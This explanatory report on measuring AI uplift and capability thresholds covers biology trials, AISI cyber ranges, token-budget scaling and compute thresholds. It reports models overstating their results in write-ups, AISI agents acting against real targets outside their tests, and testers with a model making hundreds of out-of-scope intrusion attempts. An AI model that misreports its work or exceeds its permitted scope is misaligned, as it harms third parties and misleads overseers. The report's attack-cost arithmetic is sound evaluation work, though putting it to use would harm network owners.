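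The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. The questions were very hard, and novices with models still got about five in six wrong. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without and 22% for experts. They beat the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that a novice with a model knows more than an expert with time to think.

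This study assigned participants less rigorously than Active Site's did. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did most of the question sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but the sample is small, and some participants had experience evaluating models. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without models. The overall gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but they make the exact figure unreliable.

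Models made no clear difference on one of the longer virology tasks, where people without them scored 58% and people with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that contained the key method. They suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. They also say they left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

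### Why the two results differ

Both trials compared novices who had mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet, so the age of the models cannot explain the difference. The obvious explanation is the physical work. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner has to recognise them and handle them without contaminating the sample. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe.

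But when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found frequent errors in the models' advice. This fits what Hong and colleagues saw in the DNA task, where people with models requested their materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed such a mistake at once, but a novice could spend days on it. On a multiple-choice test, the same mistake would lose one mark.

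The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, either. In the laboratory, 40% of those who had models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of the cells might have been more useful than a description. On the computer tasks, models working alone often did better than novices using models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring would be a poor strategy in a laboratory whenever a model's confidently worded answer was wrong.

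The computer study can show that models give novices access to knowledge they would struggle to find, and the laboratory trial can show whether novices can turn that knowledge into a physical result. A regulator needs to know how closely the results of the two correlate, because computer tests are much easier to repeat. The University of Virginia's School of Data Science has received $3.4 million to study this, according to *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

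### Novices or experts

Some critics think trials with novices test the wrong people. An expert knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so experts should benefit from a better model before novices do. If a regulator waits until a novice can build a virus with a model's help, trained people may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers had training. The leaders of the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, had graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an American army laboratory carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

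But novices vastly outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology, and that one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. That makes about 300 potential attackers in the general population but only 0.2 among the biologists, a ratio of 1,500 to one. If an expert who tried had a 30% chance of success, novices would match the experts' expected number of successful attacks once each novice's chance reached 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A trial with 77 people per group could not detect a rate that low. If an expert's attack would do ten times as much harm, novices would match the experts' expected harm at a 0.2% chance of success, which is still far too low for such a trial to detect.

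This arithmetic is a good reason not to dismiss novices, but it holds only if people with and without training are equally likely to want to kill, which the history gives some reason to doubt. And even if novices eventually account for most of the danger, uplift among trained people would give an earlier warning.

The most useful people to test may be those between novices and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons already refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. About half of Active Site's participants were studying biological subjects but had very little laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues found no sign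 that prior experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but this is weak evidence because very few participants had much experience.

Experts are also harder to study because their skills vary more than those of novices. One may be a recent graduate and another a professor with twenty years in virology, so a small trial could easily put the better scientists in one group. Researchers can avoid this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, varying the order, and comparing each expert's two results. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

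### Trials with trained biologists in 2026

Anthropic has done some of this work on its own models and describes it in their system cards, the safety reports it publishes with them. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no experience of weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. They did not have to carry it out. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the whole procedure fail.

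The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Biologists who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of the older Opus 4.5. The conditions differed slightly and each group had ten people, so the difference is probably weak evidence about which model is better. Trials this small can overstate or understate how much a model helps.

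In June 2026 Anthropic also reported an exercise on a harmless problem, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. It paired six biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave each pair Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. The pairs produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

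Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and the specialists came out slightly ahead, according to its September 2026 card. The graders still could not reliably tell whose work was whose, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The change of winner means little with only three teams against three in June and two against three in September. The exercises are evidence that a model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but they do not measure uplift over the internet, because neither had a group without the model. The 72.5 days is therefore the graders' guess at what would have happened without the model.

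The cards differ on who gains most. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where they knew least, although one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. The Mythos 5 chemistry tests suggested that the model helped users more when they already knew more. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The expert's caution seems to reconcile these findings, because a novice may feel more helped than an expert and still come away with a plan that doesn't work.

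### Penetration testers with and without a model

Uplift is easier to measure in cybersecurity, since researchers can give everyone an identical network to attack. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a model. Both members had eight hours. The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working through Claude Code, a program that lets a model write and run code.

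Testers earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, up to eight for taking complete control of a machine. Those with the model averaged 65.95 points, against 26.75 for those without, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the model reached something of value on the internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without a model. The same model working alone found many weaknesses but never got inside, so in this test a person working with the model succeeded more often than either did alone.

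The highest score, 158, went to a tester with no model, so the average may overstate the gain for an intelligence service with staff that skilled. It may also overstate what the model adds to ordinary practice. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience and found that 95% had used AI tools for it in the past year. If the participants were similar to those surveyed, many of those without a model were working without tools they normally had.

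The model also made testers more likely to exceed the limits of the job. Fifteen of the 20 testers who had it took at least one action against a machine they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 who did not. The group with the model made 505 such attempts in total, and the group without it made eight. If the hospital's security team did the same, it would accidentally probe a supplier or another hospital, and anyone monitoring its account might reasonably mistake it for an attacker.

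### What limits the user besides the model

A model can greatly speed up one part of a job and leave the rest as slow as before. If it makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If coding were 36% of the work of producing a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would give roughly that 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. Downloads also depend on whether people want the software. A criminal who sells hacking tools faces some of the same limits. An intelligence service that writes a tool for its own staff needs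 no customers, so a study of commercial software could underestimate what the service would gain.

Ideas in AI research have to be tested in experiments, which take time and computing power. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method. Epoch tested models working alone, so the result does not measure how much they would help a researcher. It suggests that paying for experiments was not enough without someone to choose good ones and check the results. A large AI company has both the researchers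 and the computing power, and could gain far more from the same model than a small group with neither.

An attacker on a real network has to find weaknesses and also get past defenders, who may notice the intrusion, disconnect a machine or change a password halfway through. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether a defender would have noticed the tester, so a model that finds more weaknesses by trying more things could score well and still get its user caught. The 505 attempts outside the permitted area hint at how noticeable such an attack might be. An intelligence service has patience and experience in avoiding detection, which a beginner with the same model would lack.

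In biology, the user needs hands-on skill, equipment and materials. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, so its trial did not test whether users could obtain them. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 trial, non-expert teams planning hypothetical attacks reported that the model helped them least with acquisition and production, and every plan had critical gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an idea of how much these obstacles matter. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift.

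Lack of laboratory skill may be a weaker protection than it seems. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells without AI, but far fewer managed the other core tasks. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments from ordinary requests and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with breakdowns, and Turner points out that the work does not show that novices could use the laboratory for anything dangerous. Even so, it means regulators can't assume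 the limits of 2025 will hold.

### Before relying on an uplift result

A regulator should first ask how old the models were. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The time horizons METR measures on software tasks have grown more than tenfold since GPT-5, which was added to the trial in its last weeks. Progress in software may not carry over to biology, but Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice on the laboratory tasks the novices had failed. The trial is now better evidence of how novices perform without AI than of how much a current model would help them.

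METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which governments and large developers can afford. Staff are harder to find, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. The plan also depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than they thought. They can do this for a model they run themselves, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

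The regulator should also find out what tools the comparison group had. Anthropic's virology trial compared Mythos Preview with the internet and also with Opus 4.6. The first comparison helps show whether AI has made the world more dangerous, and the second helps show what this release would add. Only the comparison with the internet would capture a large increase built up from small gains over many releases.

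Participants should resemble the people the regulator fears and have enough practice to use the model well. Results also depend on whether the safeguards were on. Switching them off, as Active Site did, shows what the model could contribute if they failed, while leaving them on measures the combined effect of the model's ability and its safeguards. Nearly 90% of the novices with models in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the two conditions would produce very different results.

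If the trial found no effect, the regulator needs to know the smallest effect it would probably have detected, and whether a smaller one would still matter. It is best to settle both questions before anyone sees the data. METR says the baseline from the Active Site trial would make a future result, such as a gain of 15 percentage points, easier to interpret. A trial of the same size would probably detect a gain that large but could easily miss a five-point gain, which would let another 50 people in every thousand complete the core tasks. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop and models will have improved again by then.

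## Measuring what tools, computing budget and parallel copies add

An uplift trial shows what people achieved with a model in one setup, and another user may have a better one. The same model can fail at a task with a small computing budget and succeed with a larger one, or fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. It therefore has no single level of capability that a regulator could look up. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance, and anyone who does too little of it will underestimate the model.

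### The software and tools around a model

A model working as an agent proposes an action, such as running a program. Software called a scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Every round uses tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Testers usually cap the tokens in each run, which limits inference compute, the computation used to run the model.

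In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven sets of difficult tasks to find out how much these choices matter. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so their scaffold replaced the model's earlier work with a summary whenever the text grew past 130,000 tokens. This let the model keep working after it would have reached the limit with a simpler scaffold.

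They also let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when it was not. Attackers often get this kind of feedback without extra effort, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

Tools are harder to test realistically. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents acted against real targets outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk tests and tightened the agents' access before resuming most of its work in the autumn. This was the right decision, but it means a safe test may leave out a tool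 that an attacker would use.

In biology, the tools to worry about include specialised software that predicts the shape of a protein or proposes new genetic sequences. A general model might run such software for someone who doesn't know how, and explain the output. Measuring how much this adds would take at least three groups, one with the general model, one with the specialised software and one with both, because the two together could help more than the sum of their separate effects. McFadyen and colleagues did not test this combination. Their seven sets include medical questions, which the models answered without tools. A regulator therefore can't assume that the results from cybersecurity carry over to biology, where the tools and obstacles are different.

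### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI now estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs factories and power stations. An attack on it takes seven steps.

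AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special technical skill from the person running the model. In AISI's later figures, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at that budget. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens therefore added about six steps, compared with the roughly eight added by eighteen months of new models.

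The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. This count overstates how close it came to finishing, since AISI estimated at the time that an expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and fourteen for all 32. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps, and no run got beyond three.

Full completions followed within weeks.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
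|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first three completions in April 2026. The model averaged 22 steps, as many as the best run by any earlier model in the comparison. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

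Anthropic then gave AISI a later checkpoint, a version saved further into the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones six times in ten and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's score also rose, from 2 of 10 in the results that The Decoder, a technology news site, first reported to 3 of 10 in AISI's later account. The Cooling Tower completions are more convincing, since no model had completed it before. A regulator who tested only the first version would have missed them, even though both versions had the same name.

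By the summer these ranges were becoming too easy. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%.

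*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these networks had human defenders. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the attacker also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

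Zero Energy removed some of these limits. It had automated security controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They therefore started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, with no login credentials and no internet connection. The network was smaller than most companies', which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. Developers' cyber safeguards were off throughout, so the results show what the models can do without them, and a member of the public could do less with the released versions.

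The evidence on how much live defenders would matter is mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents could alter their methods to get past defences on individual machines, but that they left warning signals, varied widely from run to run and struggled with long sequences of steps. Such signals protect an organisation only if its tools or staff detect them. In a separate exercise, AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity.

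Results on real software are also more modest than 12 out of 12. The security company Irregular has models attack real programs and devices with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except the hardest, where neither solved anything. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved. Astra did find and exploit several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some in widely used software.

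### What ten doublings of the budget buy

AISI and Irregular studied computing budgets in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

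Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If $S_0$ is the success rate at a starting budget $B_0$, and each doubling adds $b$ points, the rate at budget $B$ is

$$S(B) = S_0 + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5.4 points each. For a price, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Ten doublings would then look like this:

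| Doublings | Tokens | Cost of one run | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | $1.70 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 million | $3.40 | 10% |
| 5 | 64 million | $54 | 32% |
| 9 | 1,024 million | $870 | 53% |
| 10 | 2,048 million | $1,741 | 59% |

Ten doublings add 54 points and multiply the cost by 1,024, to $1,741. The last doubling costs $870 and adds no more points than the first, which costs $1.70. A student would probably stop early, but an intelligence service targeting a foreign ministry could easily afford the full amount.

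The line cannot continue forever, because no success rate can exceed 100%, and the bottom rows go far beyond the budgets AISI tried. AISI compared seven models and found no plateau up to 100 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on The Last Ones, two levelled off before that point. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

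Larger budgets help much less with some kinds of work. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. On medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. They suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, run tools and check its work. If a model doesn't know a medical fact, thinking for longer will not supply it. A test of biological knowledge at a modest budget may therefore underestimate a model's ability less than a test of hacking at the same budget, although this could change if the model has tools to look things up or run experiments.

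### Trying more than once

An attacker can also start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The formula subtracts the chance that all $n$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^n$, from one. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 14 attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 99.4%. A tester who makes only ten attempts will see only failures 60% of the time. That tester could honestly report that the model never succeeded, even though an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly get in.

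Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose a model breaks into simulated networks 30% of the time on average. It might have a 30% chance at every network, in which case ten attempts at each would break into about 97% of them. Or it might always get into three networks out of ten and never into the others, in which case repetition gains nothing. METR's results for GPT-5 on longer tasks fell between these two extremes. If a bar denotes the average over all targets, then

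$$\overline{1-(1-p)^n} \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^n$$

so putting an average success rate into the formula overstates what repetition achieves whenever some targets are harder than others.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much restarting helps by comparing one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget. They counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. Ten short runs raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on a set of software repairs. Many repairs must have been too hard for any of the short runs, because ten runs with even an independent 20% chance at each repair would have solved 89% of them.

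Newer models generally gained less from restarting. On the mathematics problems, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Their results come from only twelve problems, so they show a tendency at most. A long attack probably resembles the software and mathematics tasks more than the exam, because a run that ends early may never reach the difficult part.

On a live network, an early attempt also affects later ones. A defender who notices it might repair the flaw or disconnect the machine, making the next nine attempts less likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who goes unnoticed might learn where the valuable files are and do better each time. The formula ignores both effects, and a simulation that resets after each run cannot show which is larger.

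### One difficult target or thousands of easy ones

So far we have assumed that the attacker wants to break into one particular target. An attacker can use compute for depth, which means spending more on a single task, or for breadth, which means running many copies against many targets. In the example above, spending $1,741 on one difficult target gives a 59% chance of breaking in. Splitting the same money into 1,024 runs of 2 million tokens, each against a different target of the same difficulty, would produce about 51 break-ins.

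That figure comes from adding up the chances of success:

$$E = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N$$

where $E$ is the expected number of successes among $N$ targets. Unlike the formula for repeated attempts, this holds whether or not the outcomes are independent. It also grows much faster with spending. Doubling the number of targets doubles the expected number of break-ins, while doubling the budget for one target adds about five percentage points. A model that looks harmless because it fails 95% of the time can do a great deal of damage if its user doesn't mind which targets it gets into.

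When an attacker has many possible targets, a model's price can matter more than its skill. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5 did, so an intelligence service would not choose it to break into a well-protected ministry. But a criminal looking for badly protected companies could use it to try 5,000 of them, at one run each, for about $6,000, compared with $425,000 for Opus 4.6.

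British officials describe something like this in practice. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen such a rise since September. The centre attributed the attackers' lower costs partly to cheap, capable open models, and found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Earlier in November, the centre's head, Richard Horne, had said he expected trouble from old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long, which attackers could now find and exploit on a far larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A test of the hardest thing a model can do would not show any of this as a new capability.

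The intelligence service that runs a model against thousands of foreign systems might want both depth and breadth. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 5,000 attempts would total about $840,000. If the service could run them all at once, half might finish within 16 hours. These figures assume that real networks are no harder than Zero Energy and that the company running the model doesn't notice the attacks. The possibility of such large-scale use is one reason for providers to monitor the volume of use as well as its content.

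Studying one target in depth can also make broad attacks possible. If the service spent its whole budget studying one widely used program and found a single unknown flaw, it could use that flaw against everyone who runs the program. The attacks would then tend to succeed or fail together, because a repair issued in time would protect all 5,000 systems, while a late one might protect hardly any. The expected number of break-ins could be the same as for 5,000 unrelated attacks, but the chance of an extreme result, which mass harm depends on, would be much higher.

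### Testing for the richest likely user

A rule might require stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at a certain set of attacks at least 20% of the time. The model in AISI's illustration would be exempt if tested with 2 million tokens per run, because it would succeed only 5% of the time. With about 14 million tokens, costing $12, the same model would reach 20%. Such a threshold means little unless the rule also states the budget, tools, scaffold and number of attempts.

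The right testing budget depends on which attackers the regulator is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report success across a wide range of budgets, because the high end shows what well-resourced attackers could achieve and the low end shows what almost anyone could. Even the largest affordable test may be too small to show what a state intelligence service could do. If success is still rising at the highest budget tested, the regulator should treat the result as a minimum and allow a margin above it. AISI took this view of Zero Energy, noting that even GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

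A small fixed budget is a reasonable way to track progress over the years. AISI limits one of its sets of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks no longer distinguish between them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. But using a small budget to decide whether a model is safe would understate the danger, increasingly so if newer models continue to benefit more from extra tokens.

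Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283. Cost per success is usually high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A regulator can use the lowest point to estimate roughly what an attacker would have to pay. That amount is easier than a token count to compare with a criminal's or a state's resources. It can also change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved Zero Energy for less than half what its predecessor needed.

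Cost per success is less useful for assessing strategic harms. An attacker who wants to read one foreign ministry's messages may pay a hundred times the most economical price, so the cheapest point on the curve is a poor guide to how much that attacker would spend. For such cases, the regulator needs the success rate at the highest budget a serious opponent might use.

Testing with a large computing budget is affordable, at least in cybersecurity. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense adds up because testing requires many tasks and many repeats of each, but even a thousand runs at the average price would cost $10,000, a tiny fraction of what Active Site's laboratory trial cost. A developer that tests with a tenth of the budget its customers can buy therefore saves very little money.

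## Choosing the measure: training compute, tested capability or expected harm

A regulator could base a threshold on the computation used to train a model, on the model's test results, or on the harm that its release would probably add. The regulator cares most directly about harm, but nobody can observe it before the release. Computation is easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability. Test results indicate danger more directly than computation does and are easier to obtain than an estimate of harm, but they do not show how many people will misuse the model.

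### Counting the operations used in training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For most language models, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. It is also possible to count from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week. At that rate, 4,000 chips would need thirteen weeks to reach $10^{25}$, and real training runs are slower because chips rarely work at full speed.

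The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at $10^{26}$ and required developers to notify the government, share their safety test results and report how they protected the model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number. The 400-billion-parameter model would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

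Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. They rely on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute predict text better, which tends to make them more capable. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts small developers. But Heim and Koessler consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use it only to decide which developers must report and test their models. The test results would then determine what safeguards a model needs.

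Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubted that compute tracks risk closely, because newer small models kept outperforming older large ones and because developers could improve a model after training without using much more compute. She also argued that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of a threshold, which is only to pick out the models worth examining. Yet some of their own figures support her. They report that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They still recommended leaving that later work out of the count, because scaling laws relate performance only to the compute of the main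 run, the later work usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. The AI Act's preamble suggests including it.

Later events have supported Hooker on the choice of number. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes computation done after the main training run, although a reply there points out that McCandlish's wording leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. Anthropic had said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ model but that future ones would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Better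 methods evidently produced much of the improvement that the company had expected to come from size.

Heim and Koessler use the filter only to catch the most capable models, so it fails if it misses some of them. Catching too many models is a much smaller mistake, because tests can clear harmless models but can't detect dangerous ones that nobody tests. This is a good argument for a low threshold with light duties. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's own models. The lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

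Falling compute requirements for training also weaken the argument about verification. backslashN worries that international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and that training a capable model may soon require only a cluster small enough to escape notice.

### What the companies say they test for

Developers' own safety policies mostly set their thresholds by capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' thresholds as of July 2026, using OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and recent versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest from April 2026.

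| Field | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. *Critical:* builds working exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
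| Biological weapons | *High:* gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | *Lower:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. *Upper:* significantly helps expert-backed teams, among others, to do far more damage than COVID-19 |
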